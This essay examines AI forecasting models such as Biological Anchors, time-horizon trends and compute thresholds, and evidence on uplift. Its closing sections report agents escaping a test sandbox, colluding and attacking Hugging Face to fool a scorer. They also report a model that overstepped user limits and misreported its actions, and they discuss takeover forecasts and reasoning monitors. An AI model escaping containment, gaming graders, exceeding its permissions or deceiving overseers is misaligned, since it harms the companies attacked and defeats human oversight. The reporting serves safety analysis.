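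A person's answers to different steps are probably correlated. Someone who thinks safe AI is easy to build may also think unsafe AI is easy to stop, since both could follow from a belief that AI systems will be simple to understand. Picking each answer from a different person removes this correlation. Survey respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, somewhat above the product of the steps. A positive correlation would produce this gap, though people might also just be inconsistent.

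### Moving a threshold and bending a curve

Forecasts based on time horizons have fewer steps, but they are sensitive to similar choices. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI companies will have an "automated coder", a system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its forecasters have to choose the time horizon that such a system would need.

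According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, and his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, so it probably explains only part of the change. Kokotajlo also shortened his doubling-time estimate from 5.5 months to 4, which would take off another 15 months over ten doublings. Eli Lifland's median moved about as far, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update mentions no cut in his threshold.

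Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The model's measured time horizon was also one of the data points that led both forecasters to expect faster growth. The model could reasonably count as evidence for both changes, since a model can have a long horizon and also be more useful than that horizon suggests. But the two inputs are not independent, so a simulation that varied them separately would understate how far off both could be at once. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on uplift and revenue, which should make its dates less dependent on time horizons.

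The shape of the growth curve can matter more than the threshold. The original forecast behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that neither the data nor the arguments offered for this curve justified it.

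Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, roughly as in the simple research model with r = 1.2. All the doublings from now to infinity then take only ten times as long as the first. Compare how long it takes to reach a working year (2,000 hours) from two different starting points:

| Current horizon | Doublings needed | Time on an exponential curve | Time on the superexponential curve |
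|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11 | 11 times the first doubling | 6.9 times the first doubling |
| 1 minute | 17 | 17 times the first doubling | 8.3 times the first doubling |

Making today's AI 60 times less capable delays the exponential forecast by more than half, but the superexponential one by only about a fifth. The superexponential curve therefore makes the forecast much less sensitive to the one quantity METR measures. As with r above 1, the assumption that growth will keep accelerating largely determines the date.

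Past data can't easily settle which curve is right, because several curves can fit the same points and then diverge. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* describes six stories that fit the data. One of the builders of the AI 2027 model had originally given the superexponential curve a 45% chance. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praises the critique, describes earlier experiments with the code that set that chance to about zero.

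The AI Futures Project has published reasons for expecting superexponential growth, and Lifland released an updated model that addressed some of the objections, though titotal believes most of them still apply. The builders also argue that publishing an imperfect model lets others find its mistakes and improve it. The critique is good evidence for this, since titotal could examine the curve only because the code was public. But public code doesn't make a prior more accurate, and readers who see only the median date won't know how much that date depends on the choice of curve.

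### When physicists guessed the size of their coefficients

Physicists have tried to make such guesses more disciplined by using naturalness, the expectation that the coefficients in an effective field theory will be close to 1. A much smaller or larger coefficient would mean that observable physics is extremely sensitive to details far beyond the cutoff. *Why be Natural?* (Bain, 2019) reviews how well this expectation has worked.

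Most coefficients in the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles, are natural. In one case, expecting coefficients to be natural also led to a prediction. Two particles called neutral kaons have almost exactly the same mass, and the difference was too small to be natural unless new physics appeared below about 2 GeV. Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used this to predict the mass of the charm quark. Bain counts two other successes, but in both, physicists worked out the argument only after the discovery.

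There have also been three failures, which Bain calls "spectacular":

| Quantity | Natural size | Observed size |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Higgs particle (squared, relative to the cutoff) | About 1 | About 10⁻³⁴ |
| Cosmological constant, which affects the expansion of the universe | About 1 | Below about 10⁻¹²³ |
| A coefficient in the theory of the strong nuclear force | About 1 | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |

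The first two figures depend on the assumption that the theories remain valid up to the Planck scale, around 10¹⁹ GeV, where physicists expect gravity to become important for particles. New particles at lower energies could make the values natural. Physicists have proposed several, but experiments have not found them.

Physicists made these guesses with well-tested equations and very precise measurements, and they were still wrong by at least ten orders of magnitude. AI forecasters have much less theory and data to work from when they guess that a better learning algorithm would help by a factor of 3 to 30. This suggests that a prior should leave some probability outside the range that seems reasonable, but a hard limit at 16 years leaves none. Forethought's ranges could still be right, since natural values are more common than unnatural ones.

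Bain also discusses two objections to putting probabilities on unknown coefficients. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that the reasoning is circular, because physicists call unnatural values improbable only because they chose a probability distribution that makes them so. The philosopher John Norton makes the more basic objection that no probability distribution can represent completely neutral evidence about a coefficient, since every distribution favours some values over others.

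The three priors for r illustrate Norton's point. Each was meant to be neutral, but they put the chance of accelerating progress at 33%, 58% and 81%. The evidence about r is weak but not completely neutral, so probabilities are still useful here if forecasters publish results for several priors instead of one.

### Does the answer depend on the cutoff?

Even with good priors, these models would meet few of the conditions that make effective field theory reliable. Forethought accepts, for example, that its model leaves out the possibility that a radically new paradigm appears, or that the current one stops working soon after AI takes over the research, so it probably understates both extremes. The models also have nothing like a physical symmetry to determine how r should fall near the ceiling or which curve a time horizon should follow.

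The cutoff is the clearest difference. Physicists divide the terms in their equations into those that shrink at low energies and those that grow. They can ignore most of the shrinking terms without knowing what lies beyond the cutoff, but the growing terms can turn a small change beyond the cutoff into a large change at low energies. The Higgs mass comes from one of these growing terms, which increases with the square of the cutoff.

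In the simple research model, r determines how soon the ceiling affects the forecast. With r = 0.7, raising the ceiling from 20 doublings to 40 changes nothing for a very long time. With r = 1.2, the same change makes the final software a million times better, and reaching the ceiling takes longer by less than the length of the first doubling. A forecaster who believes that r is above 1 therefore has to account for the ceiling, however little anyone knows about it.

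Forecasters can check for this by rerunning the model with a different ceiling, which anyone can do in Forethought's online version. The prediction of three years of progress in one year should change relatively little, since even the lowest ceiling allows six years of progress. The prediction of ten years of progress in one year should change a lot, and a government that plans around it relies mainly on guesses about how much better than a human brain a learning system could be.

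## Do the parameters survive changes in how systems are built?

Rerunning a model with a different ceiling takes a few minutes, but it takes years to find out whether its parameters still track progress after developers change their methods. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report has now been tested this way for about six years, during which developers changed their methods a good deal.

### How Biological Anchors reached 2050

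Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model whose many copies would together count as transformative AI. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, then when someone could pay for it, given better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets.

For the first part, she treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough. It isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain, so she used six different answers, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives their central values and the weight she put on each:

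| Anchor | What it compares AI training with | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
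| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | | 10% |

Unlike in METR's "time horizon", "horizon" here means how much experience a model needs before its developers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time.

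For the second part, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. Prices would level off after falling a millionfold, spending would stop growing relative to the economy at 1% of the largest country's GDP, and algorithms would improve up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

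The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The cutoffs strongly affected the later dates. If effective compute had kept growing 2.5-fold a year from the 10²³ operations that trained GPT-3 in 2020, it would have passed even the evolution anchor around 2065.

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky called this the best method available for a central estimate, but he trusted it less than models of how COVID-19 spreads, partly because it needed so many assumptions.

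### The growth rate that was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander thinks the forecast's date was about twenty years too late, mostly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 show them becoming three times as efficient each year. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Alexander says Cotra had expected.

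A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the medium-horizon anchor is exactly right, growth starts from GPT-3 in 2020, and there are no cutoffs. Effective compute then has to grow by 11.5 orders of magnitude:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Source of the growth rate | Year the requirement is met |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 2049 |
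| 3.6-fold | Alexander's figure for Cotra | 2041 |
| 5.6-fold | Cotra's assumptions, but with algorithms improving threefold | 2035 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's data | 2031 |

The first row comes closest to Cotra's published median, so Alexander probably understates how far off her growth rate was. The first and last rows are 18 years apart, and correcting only the estimate for algorithms moves the date by 14 of those years.

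The anchors, which many people mocked, mattered less. Switching from the short horizon to the long one multiplies the requirement by 100,000, but with growth of 10.7-fold a year, that moves the date only from 2029 to 2034. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely change the model's results.

Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition. The study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't work directly on a task that no system could do yet. She also said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Using the study's rate without her adjustment would have moved the date in the simplified calculation only to 2043. Later research found that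 measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

A forecast that doesn't model architecture still needs coefficients. Cotra had to take this one from a different kind of AI system, and it didn't transfer. Her model also didn't show how much the coefficient mattered. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the anchors cover 13 orders of magnitude but each growth rate was a single value. The model therefore gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the one many forecasters now consider most likely.

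The conclusion that one bad number spoiled a good method is tentative. Nobody has built AGI yet, so Alexander can only compare Cotra's date with newer forecasts, and some of those aren't independent of hers. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), two later models, including one by Tom Davidson, used her method to estimate how much training computation AGI would need.

The correction also has less effect in Davidson's model. Alexander cites a 2025 recalculation that used Epoch AI's growth figures and got a date of 2030, but those figures alone moved the date only from about 2040 to late 2034. The recalculation reached 2030 only by also cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², on the assumption that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

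### Does the error vindicate the critics?

Some critics replied that Cotra was wrong and that Yudkowsky, who had rejected the whole method and expected AGI sooner, was right. They argued that averaging estimates removes noise only if each is a sensible estimate of the same thing. More than 90% of the evolution anchor is computation by nematodes, which probably has little to do with how much computation it takes to build a mind. If absurdly high and low anchors happened to cancel out, the critics saw that as a reason to distrust the estimates in the middle too.

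Alexander answers that Yudkowsky's predicted date has held up better than his reasons for it. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because someone would invent something better. Alexander thinks the first has happened so far. Developers have improved AI mainly by using more computation and refining their algorithms, and effective compute is still a workable measure.

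A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suspects that Cotra had a date in mind before she chose her inputs. The commenter thinks that if she had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed some other input to keep the date respectable, without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone replied in her defense that the image-recognition study was the only one of its kind at the time. The first commenter pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she made about five changes, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Another forecaster, who put his own inputs into her spreadsheet at the time, got a median of about 2030.

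This shows that reasonable people could get dates twenty years apart from the same model, which is a better reason to doubt the 2050 figure than the point about nematodes. It is not good evidence that Cotra was biased.

### Models that reason at length

The critics also reply that methods did change, in 2024. That September, OpenAI released the first of its o1 models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train such models with much more reinforcement learning than before, and the models use more computation each time they run. Cotra forecast training computation, which doesn't include the computation a model uses at run time.

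GPT-5 shows how much this can matter. Outside estimates suggest OpenAI trained it with about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, at most about half as many as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5 at 138 on the ECI and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI released them five months apart. Models without this kind of reasoning had been improving by 6 points a year, so the same 12-point gain would have taken them two years.

DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison, because the company made its reasoning model R1 by further training the network behind its earlier model V3. V3 scored 133 in December 2024, and R1 scored 140 less than a month later.

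Epoch AI has measured the change in several ways. One analysis puts the growth of the best ECI score at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and finds that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. (The time horizon was on a logarithmic scale.)

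A single straight line best fitted the remaining measure, which is based on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Reasoning is probably not the whole explanation for the faster growth, which began in April 2024, five months before the first o1 model. The best score among models without long reasoning rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals when it came out, which makes the first period look slow and the second look fast.

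A forecaster using the ECI to predict the best score in June 2026 would have done badly in 2024 and well in 2025. In June 2024 the best model scored 130. Extending the earlier trend of 8 points a year gives 146 for June 2026, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 162. That 16-point error is larger than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In August 2025, a forecaster who started from GPT-5's score and used the rate since o1-mini, about 15 points a year, would have predicted 162 for June 2026, almost exactly Fable 5's score.

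The trend has stayed steady since then. Growth was about 15 points a year both in the 11 months before GPT-5 and in the 10 months after it, and was still about the same when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But the individual scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, which is consistent with any rate between 11 and 19 points a year after GPT-5.

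This is good evidence that an output measure can stay predictable while developers refine one general method. All the record-setting models since late 2024 have been reasoning models, so their steady progress is little evidence of what would happen if a different method replaced them. The 2024 shift to reasoning models is the only comparable change in this data, and the old trend did not continue after it.

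A steady index can also give the wrong impression of how useful the models are. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, in November 2026 the organisation tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores.

### Laws that count training computation

Some laws use training computation to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Reasoning models make this number a poorer guide to capability:

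| Model | Training operations (outside estimates) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | More than 10²⁶ | 138 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 5 × 10²⁵ | 150 |

All three exceed the EU's threshold, so it still covers GPT-5 despite the switch to reasoning. But a threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5, which is more capable.

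Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less effective even without a change of method. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer can match an old 10²⁵-operation model with about 4 × 10²³ operations. Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models over the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ operations. Extending current trends, it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator who keeps the threshold fixed will therefore have to examine many models that are no longer unusual, and may miss models below the threshold that are just as capable as those the law was written for.

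Computation at run time is harder to regulate this way, because it depends on how people use a model after its release. Raw operations are also a poor measure of it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

The best argument for thresholds based on training computation is that developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Such thresholds work reasonably well as a first filter for deciding which models to test, but badly as a measure of danger. Legislators will have to update them regularly to keep them useful even as a filter.

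### Is the time-horizon trend really about computation?

METR's trend shows that time horizons have grown exponentially but doesn't explain why. Without an explanation, forecasters can't tell which changes would break it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, propose that the growth comes from computation, both directly and through better algorithms. Their model has two equations:

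Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training computation, and A measures how much better algorithms multiply its effect. E is the computation that researchers use for experiments. The coefficient β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ sets how much more experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also take constant shares of a developer's computation, then

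growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of computation

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training computation rises by 1%. Both the horizon and computation grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and his co-authors infer that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14.

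They tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used much the same algorithms for models of very different sizes. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times as much training computation makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. One slope fitted both families well across four orders of magnitude, although the gains shrank slightly for the largest models. They do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and they estimated Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks.

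Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, under which computation begins to grow more slowly around 2028. A 50% horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For the same horizon at an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further away and so more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If the shrinking gains among the largest models are real, the delays get longer, and the delay for a 50% horizon of one week rises from two years to seven.

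The model assumes that computation, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out the software explosion that Forethought studies. Adding human researchers to the equations changes little, since halving computation growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But enough AI researchers could make horizon growth independent of computation growth if they can make progress with few experiments.

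The forecasting model already has difficulty explaining reasoning models. It starts from a horizon doubling time of seven months, whereas METR's estimates since 2023 range from about three to four and a half months. Either total computation also began to grow much faster, or reasoning gave developers a longer horizon from the same computation. In the second case, the forecasting model might still predict correctly that slower growth in computation would slow the horizon's growth, but its dates would be too late.

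Its main prediction is untested because the slowdown hasn't happened yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's spending on computation was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling.

### Is it really about training data?

Another explanation starts from training data. Like Ududec's simplest model, it treats a long task as a chain of smaller ones, so halving the share of subtasks that an AI system can't handle roughly doubles the horizon. If the horizon is growing exponentially, then the share of unfamiliar subtasks is shrinking exponentially.

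On this account, the share shrinks because developers keep adding relevant examples. The amount of training data has grown roughly exponentially, which suggests a power law between data and the horizon. Moore's law is a comparable observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a similar proportion each time total production doubles. Because Wright's law relates costs to production, it can predict what happens to prices when production slows, while Moore's law only extrapolates a trend over time.

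The data explanation implies that growth should slow fairly soon. Developers are running short of useful text, so they increasingly have their models practise on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark, which uses a lot of computation. Supporters of this explanation suggest that such practice might now be growing about tenfold a year, but could soon grow only fourfold, and eventually about 1.5-fold as chips improve. If the horizon follows the same power law throughout and now doubles every four months, its doubling time would rise to about 7 months and then to about 23.

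It also implies that practice in one field may not help much in another. An AI system that has practised millions of programming problems wouldn't necessarily improve at designing biological weapons or controlling robots. A forecaster worried about biology should then track how much relevant data developers are collecting there, rather than rely on the software horizon. In Whitfill and his co-authors' model, by contrast, progress depends on the total supply of computation. The two explanations would be easiest to tell apart if computation kept growing quickly while developers stopped collecting data in one field.

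The WeirdML result fits the data explanation, since progress did not speed up on problems unlike those used in most reinforcement learning. But the explanation doesn't account well for why the same model does better with more time to reason, and its supporters are unsure why the share of unfamiliar subtasks should shrink exponentially. The explanation would also fail if someone found a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, as people do. That would be a change of method, so a forecaster with the right explanation of today's trend would still need to estimate how likely such a discovery is.

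### Have other forecasters done better?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 participants predicted the price of computation, the cost of the largest training run and the progress of image-recognition algorithms. Rose Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, which then gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs had given 78% by 2100. The superforecasters' overall views implied even later dates.

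So far, replacing one researcher's inputs with those of a large group seems to have made the forecast worse. Effective compute has grown faster than Cotra expected, but the group's inputs made the model's forecast slower. By 2023, some of the group's forecasts were already inaccurate by Epoch AI's estimates, although the participants made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date. The tournament also measured algorithmic progress with AlexNet, as Cotra had, so even a perfect answer to that question would have given the wrong rate for the most advanced models.

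Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model predicted that a leading model that year would use ten times GPT-4's training computation, but GPT-5 used about two and a half times GPT-4's. Moravec's date of 2010 was also too early, and in 1999 he moved it to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. Around 2000, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Their predictions now look much more plausible than Cotra's date, although they had far less data than she did.

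These forecasts cover different quantities and are too few to show which method is best. The errors went in both directions, so a government can't correct for them by assuming that AI will arrive earlier than forecasters say.

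## Does capability determine how much harm follows?

Even a forecaster who gets the date of a dangerous capability exactly right still has to estimate the chance of harm once such a system exists:

chance of harm = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

where "someone" can be a person or the AI system itself. Capability mainly affects the second factor, which also depends on the user's skill and the target's defences. The risk models described earlier rely heavily on expert judgement for both factors, but researchers now have some direct evidence too.

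### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, leading AI models were outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which raised the fear that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people from the Boston area who had almost no laboratory experience. All had eight weeks in a working laboratory and internet access. A randomly selected half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

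The core sequence of tasks was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves.

| | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Forecast for the core sequence | 12% | 27% |

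On the main measure, the groups differed by one person, with five successes against four. The AI group did better in other ways. Its members who succeeded at growing cells took about six days less on average, and a larger share of the group reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one. Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

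Biology experts and superforecasters made the forecasts in the last row. They were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but the trial can't show that they were wrong about uplift. They expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is inside the interval. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

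This is why Vaccaro and colleagues advise against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend testing whether the data rule out the smallest uplift that would matter. The pooled estimate is reassuring if a government worries only about a fivefold uplift on a typical task, but it doesn't settle the question if a twofold uplift would already be too much.

The trial also suggests why high test scores didn't lead to many more successes. Benchmark questions usually come from experts, who know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. The novices often received incorrect DNA sequences and may not have known enough to notice. People who used the AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The same models might have helped a trained biologist much more.

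Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants used models from mid-2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to them only partway through the study. Since then, leading models have improved considerably and people have had more time to learn how to use these tools. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

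A single trial can't show how quickly uplift rises with capability, so a forecaster who infers rising risk from rising biology scores is still guessing how fast the risk rises.

### An attack on a simulated network

Capability should matter more when the AI does all the work itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

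| Model | Full takeovers in 10 attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | Not given |

General capability was a good guide here. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from ordinary software tasks, also put Mythos Preview ahead of Opus 4.6. The growth rates were similar too. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than AISI's trend predicted. In 2025, extending METR's trend would probably have given a useful forecast of when AI could take over a small, undefended network.

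Real companies usually try to stop attackers, but AISI's network had no security staff or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first. AISI's simulated networks still had no defenders in July.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose defenders have the same chance of catching the attacker at each of the 32 steps, and that catching the attacker ends the attack. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 60% of attempts without defenders. Its chance of success would then be:

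| Chance of being caught at each step | Chance of a full takeover |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

The success rate doubled from the first version of Mythos Preview to the newer one, but raising the defenders' chance of catching the model from 1% to 10% at each step would cut that rate by a factor of about 20. The real reduction could be smaller, because a more capable model might need fewer steps or be harder to catch.

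One test of a later model suggests that these skills don't always improve together. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, found that overall hacking ability rose sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But the evasion scores in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) were almost the same, 51% and 52%, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular still thinks the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, many of which are much less secure.

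### The break-in at Hugging Face

AISI had told its models to attack, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they got out of their isolated environment, communicated with each other without permission and compromised parts of both companies' systems. An internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

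Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, describes the findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most did so to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Cotra had assumed that they wanted to steal the test answers, but they already had a way to get those. They expected the scorer to check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack did not raise their scores.

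A forecaster with good capability scores could have known that these agents had the skill to break into a company. A much weaker model couldn't have done it. But the same scores would also have fit agents that gave up when they got stuck. Some of the agents refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing.

The circumstances also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce how often it compromised infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. Changing the software and instructions doesn't retrain the model, so a single capability score for it wouldn't reflect this difference in risk.

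Some warning did come from the agents' behaviour. Cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. People could track such tendencies the way they track time horizons. Cotra suggests several to watch, including how many agents cooperate, how ambitious their unwanted goals are and how much they deceive people. These tendencies may be hard to extrapolate, though. In the typical public cases from six months earlier, a single agent had altered a test or found an answer file, and nobody could have reliably extrapolated from that to 700 agents attacking a company.

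Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with those earlier cases. She thinks leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company within six months, and that another jump in these tendencies could make them try. This forecast needs separate trends in capability and propensity. A commenter on her post wondered whether the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. If so, teaching models to stop when a task is impossible might prevent much of the danger. This would help less if future agents cared about the group's success for its own sake, and Cotra saw agents sacrifice their own results to help the others.

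### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI's next two flagship models show that greater capability can come with better or worse behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

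OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

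In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its less capable predecessor, but the more capable GPT-6.1 Astra did not behave better than GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who assumed that behavior always improves with capability, or always worsens, would have been wrong about one of the two models. The tests may also miss problems. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting.

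Capability and propensity may still be connected. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Persistence helps a model finish long tasks, so it probably raises its time horizon. It also gives the model more opportunities to exceed its permissions, and OpenAI lists persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the causes of the Hugging Face incident. A rising time horizon could therefore be a reason to test for overreach, though a forecaster can't use it to calculate how much overreach will occur.

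### When people can read the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI systems to check it for signs of trouble. This can reduce the harm from a model without making it less capable. OpenAI did not run these monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It later applied its current monitoring system to the records and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This conclusion benefits from hindsight, partly because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors, but it suggests that the same agents could have done much less damage with monitoring.

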